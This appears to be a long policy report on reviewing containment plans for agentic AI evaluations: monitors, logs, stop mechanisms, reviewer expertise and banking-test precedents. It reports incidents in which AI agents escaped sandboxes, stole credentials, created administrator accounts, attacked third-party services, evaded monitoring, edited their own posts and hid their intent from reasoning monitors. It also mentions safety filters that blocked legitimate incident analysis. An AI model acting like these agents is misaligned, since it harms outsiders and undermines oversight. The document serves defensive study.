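A monitor that judges each step in advance can't take the agent's later steps into account. For example, downloading a scanner and listing the machines on a network may both be part of the exercise, and the violation may become clear only when the agent points the scanner at a stranger's server. Monitors that follow the whole run can detect this sequence, but usually only after part of it has happened. At OpenAI, reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can then read the full transcript to decide whether a human should step in.

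In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a DNS fault. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was much faster than in July, but an agent taking 200 actions an hour, as in the hypothetical test, would have taken about 60 actions in those 18 minutes.

Reading the transcripts after the test gives the fullest picture but comes too late to prevent harm, though it can identify victims and show what the live monitors missed. Before its incident, AISI already combined manual review with a language-model monitor to catch cheating, but no dedicated monitor was running during the July cyber test. A plan that includes monitoring should therefore specify which monitors can block an action, which can only raise an alert, and which read the logs later.

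Live monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *OpenAI stärkt nach KI-Hacks Schutzvorkehrungen bei Tests*. A team could save money by checking only one action in ten, but it would then miss at least nine out of ten single-action violations. Reviewers should ask what share of the activity each monitor checks.

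### How far to trust written reasoning

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), "monitorability" means how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The models in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) often wrote in their reasoning that they planned to cheat, so a second language model could catch them by reading it. But when the researchers penalised the models for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the developer has trained the model to keep certain thoughts out of its reasoning.

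Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a later study by OpenAI and several universities that tested whether 13 models could change their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, which suggested that they would struggle to disguise their reasoning deliberately.

The study did not include the models that caused trouble in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. In AISI's cheating study, some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the flagged steps. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI studied Mythos 5 after the July incident and found that the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. A monitor that relied on the model's stated view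 of the harm would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack.

A model's reasoning can also mislead its monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses for the actions, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

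A team can run both kinds of monitor and respond if either raises an alarm. In the AISI simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, and about 0.19 × 0.51 = 10% if the two monitors' misses were independent. This supports keeping a monitor that sees only actions, as AISI now does, because the agent's explanations cannot influence it. Responding to alarms from either monitor also means handling more false alarms.

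Two monitors may still miss the same violations, especially if they come from the same model family. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An evaluation team should settle such terms before the review, so reviewers can test the monitors it will use.

### Testing a monitor with planted violations

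A reviewer can measure how often a monitor fails by planting violations and counting the misses. In the hypothetical test, a scripted agent could try to contact an address off the target list, use another run's password or change a log entry, all inside the sealed range. The reviewer mixes these attempts with ordinary activity, schedules some at night and does not tell the people on call when to expect them.

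A planted violation should count as caught only if an alert reaches a person in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that some workloads launched by OpenAI's agents ran unmonitored, and that in one case a monitor recorded findings without alerting anyone. A test of the detection software alone would have missed the second problem.

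Suppose the monitor catches all 100 planted violations. If its true miss rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against a miss rate much above 3%, but a rate of 2% remains quite possible. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials would lower it to about 1% (0.99^300 is about 4.9%). A single miss in 100 trials raises the limit to about 4.7%.

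These limits assume that the trials are independent. A team that needs 300 cases quickly might write 10 scenarios and produce 30 variations of each. If the monitor catches either every variation of a scenario or none, the test amounts to 10 trials, and a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 26%. Reviewers should ask how many different scenarios the team used.

The limits also apply only to violations like the planted ones, which may be easier to catch than real ones. People who write test cases tend to make the violation clear so that everyone can agree on whether the monitor caught it. In a real run, the violation may develop over thousands of steps, each close to the assigned task. Test writers also draw on known incidents, probably the same ones the monitor's designers studied. And an agent told to break a rule has no need to justify itself, whereas Mythos 5 produced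 reasons for continuing.

Using a live model instead of a script makes the behaviour more natural, but the model may suspect it is being tested. According to Exame, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex. A model that suspects a test may behave differently, so its violations may not be typical.

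The AISI simulation, in which the monitor missed 19% of violations, gives a rough standard for comparison. A monitor with that miss rate would almost never catch all of 100 planted cases. If a team's monitor does, it may be better than the one in the simulation, or the cases may be easier. The reviewer can check whether the cases are too easy by giving them to a monitor with known weaknesses. If that monitor also catches all of them, the test is too easy.

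Recordings of real incidents avoid some of these problems. OpenAI retrospectively tested its monitors on a recording of the Hugging Face activity, and the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. Anthropic says its internal systems would have immediately flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test. A reviewer could check this by running AISI's transcripts through those systems, along with recordings that Anthropic has never seen.

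OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. Reviewers could ask for the same kind of attack on the monitors, in which the models try to complete a harmless but forbidden action unnoticed. This would produce fewer test cases than a script would, but they would probably be harder to catch.

### Eight alerts an hour

A sensitive monitor produces false alarms, and even a low rate can create a lot of work. The hypothetical test involves 576,000 actions. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 576 false alarms in 72 hours, or eight an hour. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 80 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one person can do. Keeping two people on duty for the whole test would take 18 eight-hour shifts.

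Some hours will bring more alerts than average. If the alerts arrive independently, about eight of the 72 hours will bring 12 or more. The alerts may cluster more than that, because 40 runs built from one template can reach the same confusing step at about the same time.

Nearly all of these alerts would be false. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs, and 40 runs at that rate would produce about six. Even if the monitor caught all six, only about one alert in 97 would be real. Someone who has dismissed false alarms all night may dismiss a real one too, so the planted violations should also test the people who read the alerts.

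The plan has to name those people for every hour of the test, including nights. It also has to define what happens to a flagged action when nobody answers. If the action goes ahead, the monitor gives no live protection while the staff are asleep. Under OpenAI's rule, flagged activity stops unless a person decides in time that the alarm is false. That is safer, but without night staff, false alarms would stop about 32 of the 40 runs in the hypothetical test by morning. An agent takes 1,600 actions in eight hours, so its chance of getting through the night without a false alarm is 0.999^1600, or about 20%.

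A team that loses most of its runs overnight will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Reviewers can suggest running ten agents at a time instead of 40, which reduces alerts to two an hour. One person can handle that, although the test then takes 12 days. The team could also run the agents only during working hours. Both options delay the results, and a team that rejects them should show that it has enough night staff.

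Monitors that end a run automatically need a much lower false-alarm rate than those that send alerts to people. Each run in the hypothetical test has 14,400 actions. For nine runs in ten to finish without a false stop, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 137,000. A narrow rule, such as blocking connections to forbidden addresses, may achieve that rate, but a broad judgement about whether an agent is behaving suspiciously probably cannot. A sensible plan lets narrow monitors end runs and sends alerts from broader ones to people.

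Teams can also reduce the load by having a second model check each alert before a person sees it. But every additional check can discard a real violation. If three successive stages each pass on 95% of the real violations they receive, only 0.95³, or about 86%, reach a human. The reviewer therefore has to measure misses and false alarms for the whole chain, at the settings the team will use. If a team reports its miss rate at the most sensitive setting and its false-alarm rate at the least sensitive one, the monitor will look better than it is at any single setting.

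### Complete logs

Investigators depend on the logs to find what the live monitors missed. After Anthropic overlooked its January incident in its first search, Raftari concluded that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that it has every transcript, that nobody has tampered with the logs and that the search is sensitive enough. He also wants independent validation.

A reviewer can check which runs the team records by comparing two counts that different organisations keep. If each action in the hypothetical test requires one call to the model, the developer's usage records should show about 576,000 calls, and the contractor's logs should contain about the same number of actions. A large difference could mean that some runs went unrecorded or that somebody used the model outside the test. Both counts should include activity by any further agents that the agents start,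 since OpenAI's monitoring gap concerned that kind of activity. OpenAI now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to terminate workloads that do not meet this requirement.

Outsiders have found such gaps when companies let them look. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside assessors check whether monitors cover the important activity, whether their flags are reliable and whether staff handle those flags properly. The traffic setting that METR found at Anthropic was one of several previously unknown weaknesses that a single employee discovered in three weeks. METR and Redwood Research later found a flaw at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production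 safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A reviewer who finds a gap should repeat the test after the repair.

Reviewers should also check who can alter the records. Even an agent that can't reach the logs can falsify them if the logging program records what the agent reports instead of what its tools received. Staff can also destroy evidence accidentally, for example by deleting logs to save disk space. To make changes detectable, the team can give each log entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Somebody who controls the whole system could recalculate every fingerprint, so the team should send the latest one to an outside party every hour.

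Records on other people's sites need separate copies. After someone publicly challenged the activity of AISI's agent on GitHub, the agent edited its earlier messages, so a link to the page would have led investigators to the edited version.

Complete and unaltered logs are of little use if a search of them misses incidents. METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face incident to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there was too much material for people to read. A reviewer can test a search the same way they would test a monitor, by planting incidents and counting how many it finds. The planted incidents should be real runs that pass through the ordinary logging system, because adding finished transcripts to the archive would not test whether every run reaches the archive.

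The plan should also state how long the team keeps the logs. Anthropic's staff found the January incident in August, so a team that deleted its logs after six months would probably have lost the evidence.

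## Reviewing the stop mechanisms

An alert limits harm only if it leads to a stop, and that can take hours. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI at 12:03 UTC to unusual activity on its research network, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud service, took full control of a machine behind the package service and created a new administrator account. OpenAI linked the alert to the evaluation only later, so responders probably spent part of that time finding out what to stop.

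Reviewers need to examine all four parts of a stop: the condition that triggers it, the person or program that acts on the condition, the technical means of halting the agents, and the proof that everything has ended.

### Conditions written in advance

The person on call should be able to tell without discussion whether a stop condition has occurred. "Suspicious behaviour" is too vague, but "a connection to an address not on the allowlist" is clear enough for a program to act on. Raftari proposes fixing two thresholds before the test. The system pauses for review at the lower threshold, and blocks the action and ends all related runs at the higher one. The conditions below are proposals for the hypothetical test.

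| Condition | Response | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox connects to an address off the allowlist | Automatic stop | All |
| An agent obtains a right that is not in the plan | Automatic stop | All that share the service involved |
| A monitor or a log stops working | Automatic pause | All that depend on it |
| A message from one run turns up in another | Automatic pause | All |
| An agent writes that its target may be real | Automatic pause, then human review | That run |
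| An agent makes no progress for six hours | Automatic pause, then human review | That run |

The six-hour limit is a guess, but some limit is sensible. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. But AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a short limit may make a model look weaker than it is.

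A team can also stop because it has learned enough. AISI's open-source tool optstop ends the parts of an evaluation whose estimates are already precise and continues where uncertainty is high. A team could use the same method to reduce the number of dangerous runs.

### Actions before halt

Reviewers can estimate how much the agents will do before a stop takes effect:

**actions before halt = runs × actions per hour × (time to detect + time to decide + time to terminate)**

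In the hypothetical test, a stop that takes an hour allows 40 × 200 × 1 = 8,000 actions, and one that takes three minutes allows 400. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Terminate | Actions before halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides while the runs continue | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min | 8,000 |
| The same monitor pauses the runs, and a person decides afterwards | 15 min | 0 | 1 min | about 2,130 |
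| A narrow rule detects a forbidden connection and pauses the runs | 2 min | 0 | 1 min | 400 |

Pausing first removes the decision time from the total, because people can deliberate while the agents are paused. OpenAI has chosen a slower rule, under which it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Together, the two periods would allow about 8,000 actions in the hypothetical test.

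AISI stopped the out-of-scope activity about an hour after the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. If detection took 72 hours, halving the response time would have prevented less than 1% of the actions, while detecting the activity within an hour would have prevented about 97%. A reviewer who looked only at the response time would have missed the slow detection.

The formula assumes a steady rate of activity and does not measure harm. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions between 9 July and 13 July, when the company cut off access. That averages under 200 an hour, less than the rate of a single agent in the hypothetical test, though OpenAI's agents were also active elsewhere.

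Raftari would therefore compare the time needed for an alert and a stop with the shortest observed time to a harmful effect. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 05:04 working Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff might not have been notified of the upload within those 29 minutes. The company's retrospective test suggests that its monitors would have flagged earlier steps in time, but a plan should not depend on an attack starting slowly.

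### One run or all of them

With eight alerts an hour and ten minutes to review each, pausing all 40 runs for every alert would add 80 minutes of pauses for each hour's alerts, so the test would never advance. Pausing only the run that triggered the alert would lose 80 of the 2,400 minutes that 40 agents run in an hour, or about 3%. Alerts from broad, error-prone monitors should therefore pause only the run that triggered them.

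If one agent's way out may also be open to the others, the team has to stop every run. Stopping only that agent would leave the other 39 taking a combined 7,800 actions an hour.

The same cause can affect more than one test. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI is now developing tools that halt evaluations by workload, agent or evaluation type. These tools need a complete list of the models in use. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the affected model family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

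Responders may need to take the model itself out of use. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. A plan should name who can order this, since other teams may be using the model for unrelated work.

### Means that the agent cannot reach

An instruction to stop is not enough because the agent may ignore it. Cutting off access to the model prevents the agent from issuing new commands, but programs it has already started keep running. Freezing the virtual machine halts those programs and preserves the evidence in the machine's memory, but it doesn't affect credentials the agent has copied elsewhere or programs it has installed on someone else's computer. The team therefore needs to block traffic, freeze the machines, cut off the model and cancel the credentials, preferably with a single command.

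Raftari wants the stop mechanism to use accounts and infrastructure that the agent cannot access. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents also took over parts of the evaluation system that other agents were using. OpenAI reports no attempt to block the shutdown, but a stop command that passed through those systems would have worked only if the agents did not interfere with it.

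A stop mechanism can also fail by accident, so the reviewer should ask what the agents do when it breaks. Raftari's expiring authorisations would help. Suppose an authorisation lasts five minutes and a program outside the sandbox must keep renewing it. If that program or its connection fails, the runs halt without anyone acting. The 40 agents could take at most about 670 actions after the last renewal.

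### Proof that everything has ended

OpenAI reports that on 11 July an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's machines to check a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Shutting down the agent's sandbox would not have removed the script. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that the models had also created. Agents had also obtained access tokens valid for a year.

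The plan should list everything the team must check after a stop, such as running programs, scheduled tasks, accounts, credentials and files on outside services. The team should use records that the agents could not change to confirm that the stop worked. The model developer's usage records should show no further calls from the test, and the network gateway should show no further traffic. For anything outside its control, the team needs confirmation from the owner. AISI, for example, worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

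Responders may want an AI model to help them read the logs and analyse what the agents left behind. Siddik reports that the safety filters of commercial models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of real attack commands because the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Before the test starts, an evaluation team should arrange access to a model that will do this work and try it on sample attack code.

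### Rehearsing and timing the stop

To rehearse a stop, the reviewer should trigger a stop condition in the sealed range at night, with all 40 runs active, and record when the alert appears, when someone acts and when the last program halts. In some rehearsals, the first person on call should not answer. The reviewer can also plant a background program, a spare account and a file on a decoy server, then check whether the team finds them.

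The slowest result matters more than the average. Suppose five rehearsals take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 25 minutes. The average is nine minutes, which would allow 1,200 actions, but the slowest stop would allow about 3,300. Reviewers should judge the plan by the 25-minute result until the team has found and fixed the cause of the delay. The team should rehearse again whenever it changes the environment or the duty list.

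### Why staff hesitate, and what false stops cost

Signals in a hacking test are often ambiguous. The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Agents in a hacking exercise do this routinely. Axios reports that OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but a tired person on call could easily take such an alert as a sign of normal activity.

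The losses from stopping are also more immediate than the benefits. If a team stops the hypothetical test after 60 hours without saving its state, it loses 2,400 hours of running time. AISI's Zero Energy runs cost about $11 an hour, and at that rate the team would lose roughly $26,000. The results may also arrive too late for the model's planned release. Whoever orders the stop will have to explain these losses, whereas much of the harm from continuing would fall on strangers.

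Reviewers can ask the team to reduce the cost of stops by saving the state of every run each hour. A false stop would then lose at most 40 hours of running time across all runs, or about $440. The saved state must include the simulated network as well as the agent's machine, or connections may break when the run resumes. Before the test, the team should check that a paused run continues normally.

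False stops can also distort the score. Suppose 12 of the 40 runs succeed and false alarms permanently end eight others. The success rate is 30% if the team counts those eight as failures and 37.5% if it leaves them out. If all eight would have succeeded without the false alarms, the rate would have been 50%. The team should report stopped runs separately and decide in advance whether to repeat them.

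Writing stop conditions in advance helps because the person on call then only has to check whether one has been met, not weigh a stop against a release date. The plan should state that nobody will be penalised for following it, even if the alarm proves false. Raftari predicts that fixed thresholds and a central incident command would shorten the time from detection to containment, but he presents this as an untested hypothesis.

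### A permitted way for the agent to give up

An agent needs a permitted option when its task is impossible. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to set a particular time on a social-media post, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which may have encouraged similar behaviour later.

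Raftari would let an agent decline to continue, in addition to the commands for reporting a blocked task, requesting a review and ending the run. Any of these commands should at least pause the run. An agent that requests a review at night must not be able to continue while it waits for an answer.

The scoring rules affect whether an agent has a reason to use these commands. Suppose the prompt offers one point for a solution and nothing for any other outcome. An agent that sees a 2% chance of solving the task by going out of scope can expect 0.02 points from trying and none from reporting that it is stuck. The team could offer partial credit for correctly reporting that the task is blocked, and no credit if the agent breaks the rules. This may not change habits the model learned in training, so the commands do not replace any barrier.

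An easy exit may lead a model to give up on tasks it could have solved, so that the developer underestimates it. But Raftari hypothesizes that an exit after repeated failure would reduce attempts to get around the boundary on unsolved tasks, without much effect on solvable ones. A team can test this on a sealed range by giving agents a mix of solvable and impossible tasks, with and without the exit. The test would need many repetitions, because a fall from 12 solved tasks in 20 to 10 could easily be due to chance.

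### Restarting after a halt

Anyone on the duty list should be able to halt the test, but restarting it should require the agreement of the security lead and the pre-test reviewers, because a restart counts as a new test. The head of the evaluation can make the case for restarting but should not decide alone. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end activity after an incident and who may approve resuming it.

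The decision to restart testing requires evidence that the team has found the cause, removed what the agents left behind and tested the repair, not just a few blocked attempts. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The failed attempts showed only that those particular requests did not work, and OpenAI does not say whether it had relied on them when it resumed testing. The supervised attack that Raftari recommends before a restart would have been a better test.

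The team also has to consider what the model has learned. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Cleaning the environment did not remove that experience from the model. To restart with the same model, the team therefore needs either a reason to expect different behaviour or barriers that work even if the behaviour stays the same.

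Before restarting, the team should search earlier runs for the same problem. Anthropic first scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The result is also weaker evidence because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. The initial scan could also miss misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

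Finally, whoever decides on a restart should read all the warnings from the environment together, including those that seemed minor. Suppose, for illustration, that a team thinks there is a 1% chance that agents have found a way out, and that a certain kind of warning is four times as likely if they have. After one warning the chance is about 4%, and continuing may seem reasonable. After three independent warnings it is about 39%. If three people each see only one of these warnings, all of them may decide to continue, although together they have enough evidence to stop. Several alerts with the same cause should count as one warning.

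Raftari wants a shared record of evidence and would treat near misses like successful breaches. His warning signs include repeated task failure, attempts to probe the boundary, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, new privileges and gaps in monitoring. Each environment should have one named person who keeps this record for every team that uses it, and a rule such as "three independent warnings in 30 days stop all runs". A repair should not reset the count, because agents may find a different flaw, as OpenAI's agents did.

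## What reviewers need to know and to see

Anyone who reads a test environment's warnings must be able to interpret them. A port sweep, for example, may be a routine step in a hacking exercise or the first sign of an escape, and judging which is more likely requires understanding both the network and the agent. Reviewing the rest of a containment plan requires more kinds of expertise, as well as evidence that companies normally keep from outsiders.

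### Four kinds of expertise

| Part of the review | Typical question | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | What else can the scoring program's account control? | Network and cloud security |
| Internet access | Does the block still work if an agent gains administrator rights in its sandbox? | Network and cloud security |
| Monitoring | Do the planted violations resemble what this model does when it is stuck? | Behaviour of AI agents |
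| Stop mechanisms | What keeps running after the team freezes the sandboxes? | Incident response |
| All of these | Which of the agent's actions or answers could hurt someone outside the test? | The hazard itself, such as hacking or biology |

An experienced attacker might have noticed that anyone could publish the missing software package named in Irregular's exercise. In a biological test, a biologist can judge which transcripts would help a novice and whether the materials an agent could order are dangerous, but a security engineer probably can't.

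One person rarely has all four kinds of expertise, because people acquire them in different jobs. A network engineer reviewing OpenAI's package service would have asked whether it could reach the internet, but might not have expected agents to use it as a message board. A researcher who studies agents might have expected that but overlooked a mistake in the firewall rules.

Outsiders also lack knowledge of the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) reports that METR called one flaw in Anthropic's monitoring "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. The evaluation team therefore has to provide an engineer who can answer the reviewers' questions.

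### The smallest workable team

Three reviewers could be enough for the hypothetical cyber-range test: a network and cloud security engineer, a researcher who has worked with AI agents and their monitors, and an incident responder who has also carried out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). The responder's experience as an attacker would provide the necessary knowledge of the hazard. A biological test would need a biologist as a fourth reviewer, since the other three are unlikely to know the subject.

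At least two reviewers should read each part of the plan, so that a second reader might notice a specialist's mistake. Because the team is small, each member needs a named substitute. The team can bring in other people for narrow questions, such as how a particular cloud provider handles permissions.

### How European banks get permission to attack themselves

The closest precedent for reviewing such a test comes from finance. In a threat-led penetration test, specialists attack a bank's live systems with methods that real criminals or hostile states would probably use, and the bank's defenders do not know it is a test. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires selected institutions to undergo these tests, at least every three years according to Regulation Tomorrow. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission,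 2025) contains the detailed rules. They follow TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank (ECB) testing framework, but the ECB's guide for large banks (2025) explains that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

Such a test can crash critical systems or expose customers' data, so a public authority takes part in every phase. Once the authority notifies a bank that a test is due, the bank has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit a scope document. The scope document must list every critical or important function of the bank and explain why each is in or out of the test. For each function in the test, it also names the computer systems involved and any outside company that runs them. The bank's management body approves the document, and then the authority does.

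The bank must also revise the risk assessment if the authority considers it inadequate, and it may not hire testers who the authority believes fall short of the requirements. The testers then write an attack plan that covers permitted and forbidden techniques, risk controls, expected routes and a schedule. They can start only when the authority and the bank have both approved the plan. Later changes to the timeline, scope or targets also need approval. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports.

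A control team inside the bank manages the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible, but requires its members, between them, to know the bank's business, its computer systems, risk management, project management, security testing and attackers' current techniques. The leader needs the authority to take full control of the test and direct access to senior management. The ECB's estimates for the four phases add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours of work for the leader, spread over about 60 weeks.

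An outside testing firm must provide at least five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Its team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two testers with two years each. The team members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet some of these requirements, but it must reduce the resulting risks and record how it did so.

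### What carries over to AI

The scope document is probably the most useful thing to copy. An evaluation team would list every system connected to its environment, including those it considers irrelevant, and give a reason for each one it leaves out of the review. OpenAI's package service would have been on such a list. The separate approvals are also useful, because a good plan does not make up for an inexperienced team.

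The control team corresponds to the evaluation team. The authority's staff, whom the regulation calls test managers, correspond to the pre-test reviewers. The European Commission sets years of experience for testers, but it says only that test managers should be able to give advice and challenge the testers' proposals. An AI scheme that copied these rules unchanged would hardly check whether reviewers are qualified, even though it would carefully check the people who run the tests.

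The experience requirements also assume that the attackers are human. A human tester with good references has a record of respecting limits and can lose a career by ignoring them. A new model has no such record, and references for the company that runs it are no substitute. Irregular had worked for several leading developers, so it would probably have met a requirement for references.

Authorities approve a bank's scope document and attack plan if the documents are complete and would make the test effective. They consider danger mainly through the risk assessment. A pre-test review of an AI evaluation has to put danger to outsiders first, because an effective test may include open internet access. The potential victims also differ, because a bank knows the attack is coming and has agreed to the plan, while Hugging Face had not agreed to anything.

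The timetable is too slow for AI. The ECB expects preparation alone to take 24 weeks, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. The rules also contain no evidence of how many accidents the approvals have prevented, but they show that regulators consider it practical to require outside approval before a dangerous test.

### Qualifications without an established accreditation

Even in banking, DORA lets testers follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework instead of being certified by an accreditation body in an EU country, according to the text of the law published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Testers must also supply an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, according to the copy on Springlex.

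It is unclear whether any body accredits people to review AI containment plans. Writing an accreditation exam would be difficult because the review has no settled procedure. Two documents on model evaluation offer partial guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Evaluators who meet these conditions may be good at measuring a model but have little experience containing one.

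Until something better exists, whoever appoints the reviewers has to judge candidates by their previous work, their references and a practical trial. It makes more sense to count completed tests and reviews than years of experience, since few people can have spent five years containing agents this capable. The trial could use the same kind of planted faults that would measure how reliable working reviewers are. A candidate who approves an "offline" sandbox without trying to connect to anything should fail the trial, even if they hold relevant certificates.

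### From model access to environment access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide an outside evaluator's access into three aspects (access to the model, information about it, and time) and define three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and see its answers, but get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can see some of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information. At the highest level, they can examine and modify the internals and get comprehensive documentation.

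This taxonomy is designed for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so its levels don't match what a containment review needs. A reviewer with the highest level of access could study the entire model without learning whether the firewall has a gap, but could have found Irregular's live connection in minutes without any access to the model. The taxonomy's three aspects are still useful if applied to the environment instead of the model.

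| Aspect | In a model evaluation | In a containment review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | From querying the model to modifying its internals | From reading a description of the environment to running commands inside it |
| Information | Training data, internal test results, safeguards | Configuration files, network rules, incident records, staff interviews |
| Time | From none before release to more than 20 working days | Time to read the file, check the finished environment, and check it again after repairs |

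Reviewers should get the original configuration files and network rules, because a summary will include any mistaken assumptions its author made. For example, a rule that permits traffic to "internal services" may look harmless, but the list of those services can show that it isn't. Reviewers also need incident records from every team that shares the environment, including alerts that somebody closed as false.

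For the live check, reviewers need the environment the team will use. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to verify that a copy matches a company's real systems, which change constantly. In METR's assessment at Anthropic, a bug caused the monitoring to miss every call made by subagents (helper agents started by another agent). A document describing the intended coverage would not have revealed this bug.

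Reviewers may also need the model for one test, in which it looks for weaknesses in the sandbox. The evaluation team can run this test while the reviewers watch, so the reviewers don't need their own access to the model.

### Interviews and time

Staff can explain what the files leave out. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had to ask OpenAI how it had compiled the data, and then requested a more complete set of transcripts. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was still missing, because some containers had been reset or had ended early. Investigators with only the files might have assumed they were complete.

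Before a test, reviewers could separately interview the engineer who built the environment, the contractor's engineer and someone who will be on call at night. They would ask each person what can leave the sandbox and what has changed in the past month. If the answers differ, the reviewers would test those points first.

All of this takes longer than outside evaluators often get. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note in their taxonomy. A plausible schedule for the hypothetical test, though only a guess, is three working days to read the file, two for interviews and questions, two for the live check, and three for repairs and a second check. Three reviewers would spend 30 working days, a little over a third of the roughly four person-months that Barrett and colleagues needed for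 the DeepMind safety case. Only the last five days of the schedule require a finished environment, so the reviewers can do the rest while the team is building, provided that the plan no longer changes.

If the company withholds something, reviewers need to know why. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give embedded evaluators any information they request or tell them the specific reason for refusing. Pre-test reviewers could go further and treat any safety claim that depends on the withheld evidence as unproven.

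### Does showing the plan create a security risk?

The containment plan describes where the barriers are, which services they share and who is on duty at night. If it leaked, an attacker could use it to break into the test environment and perhaps gain access to an unfiltered model. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to hesitate to show it to outsiders.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine the same problem for outsiders who evaluate models. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. Drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, they rate how much each type of access adds to risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials.

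The ratings partly support the objection, since no type of access is free of risk. Evaluation data and results, the category closest to a containment plan, rate high for accidental exposure. Access to computing infrastructure, which resembles a live check, rates high for stolen credentials and for access that stays open after the work ends. The report also cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, when the whole model appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave it to approved researchers.

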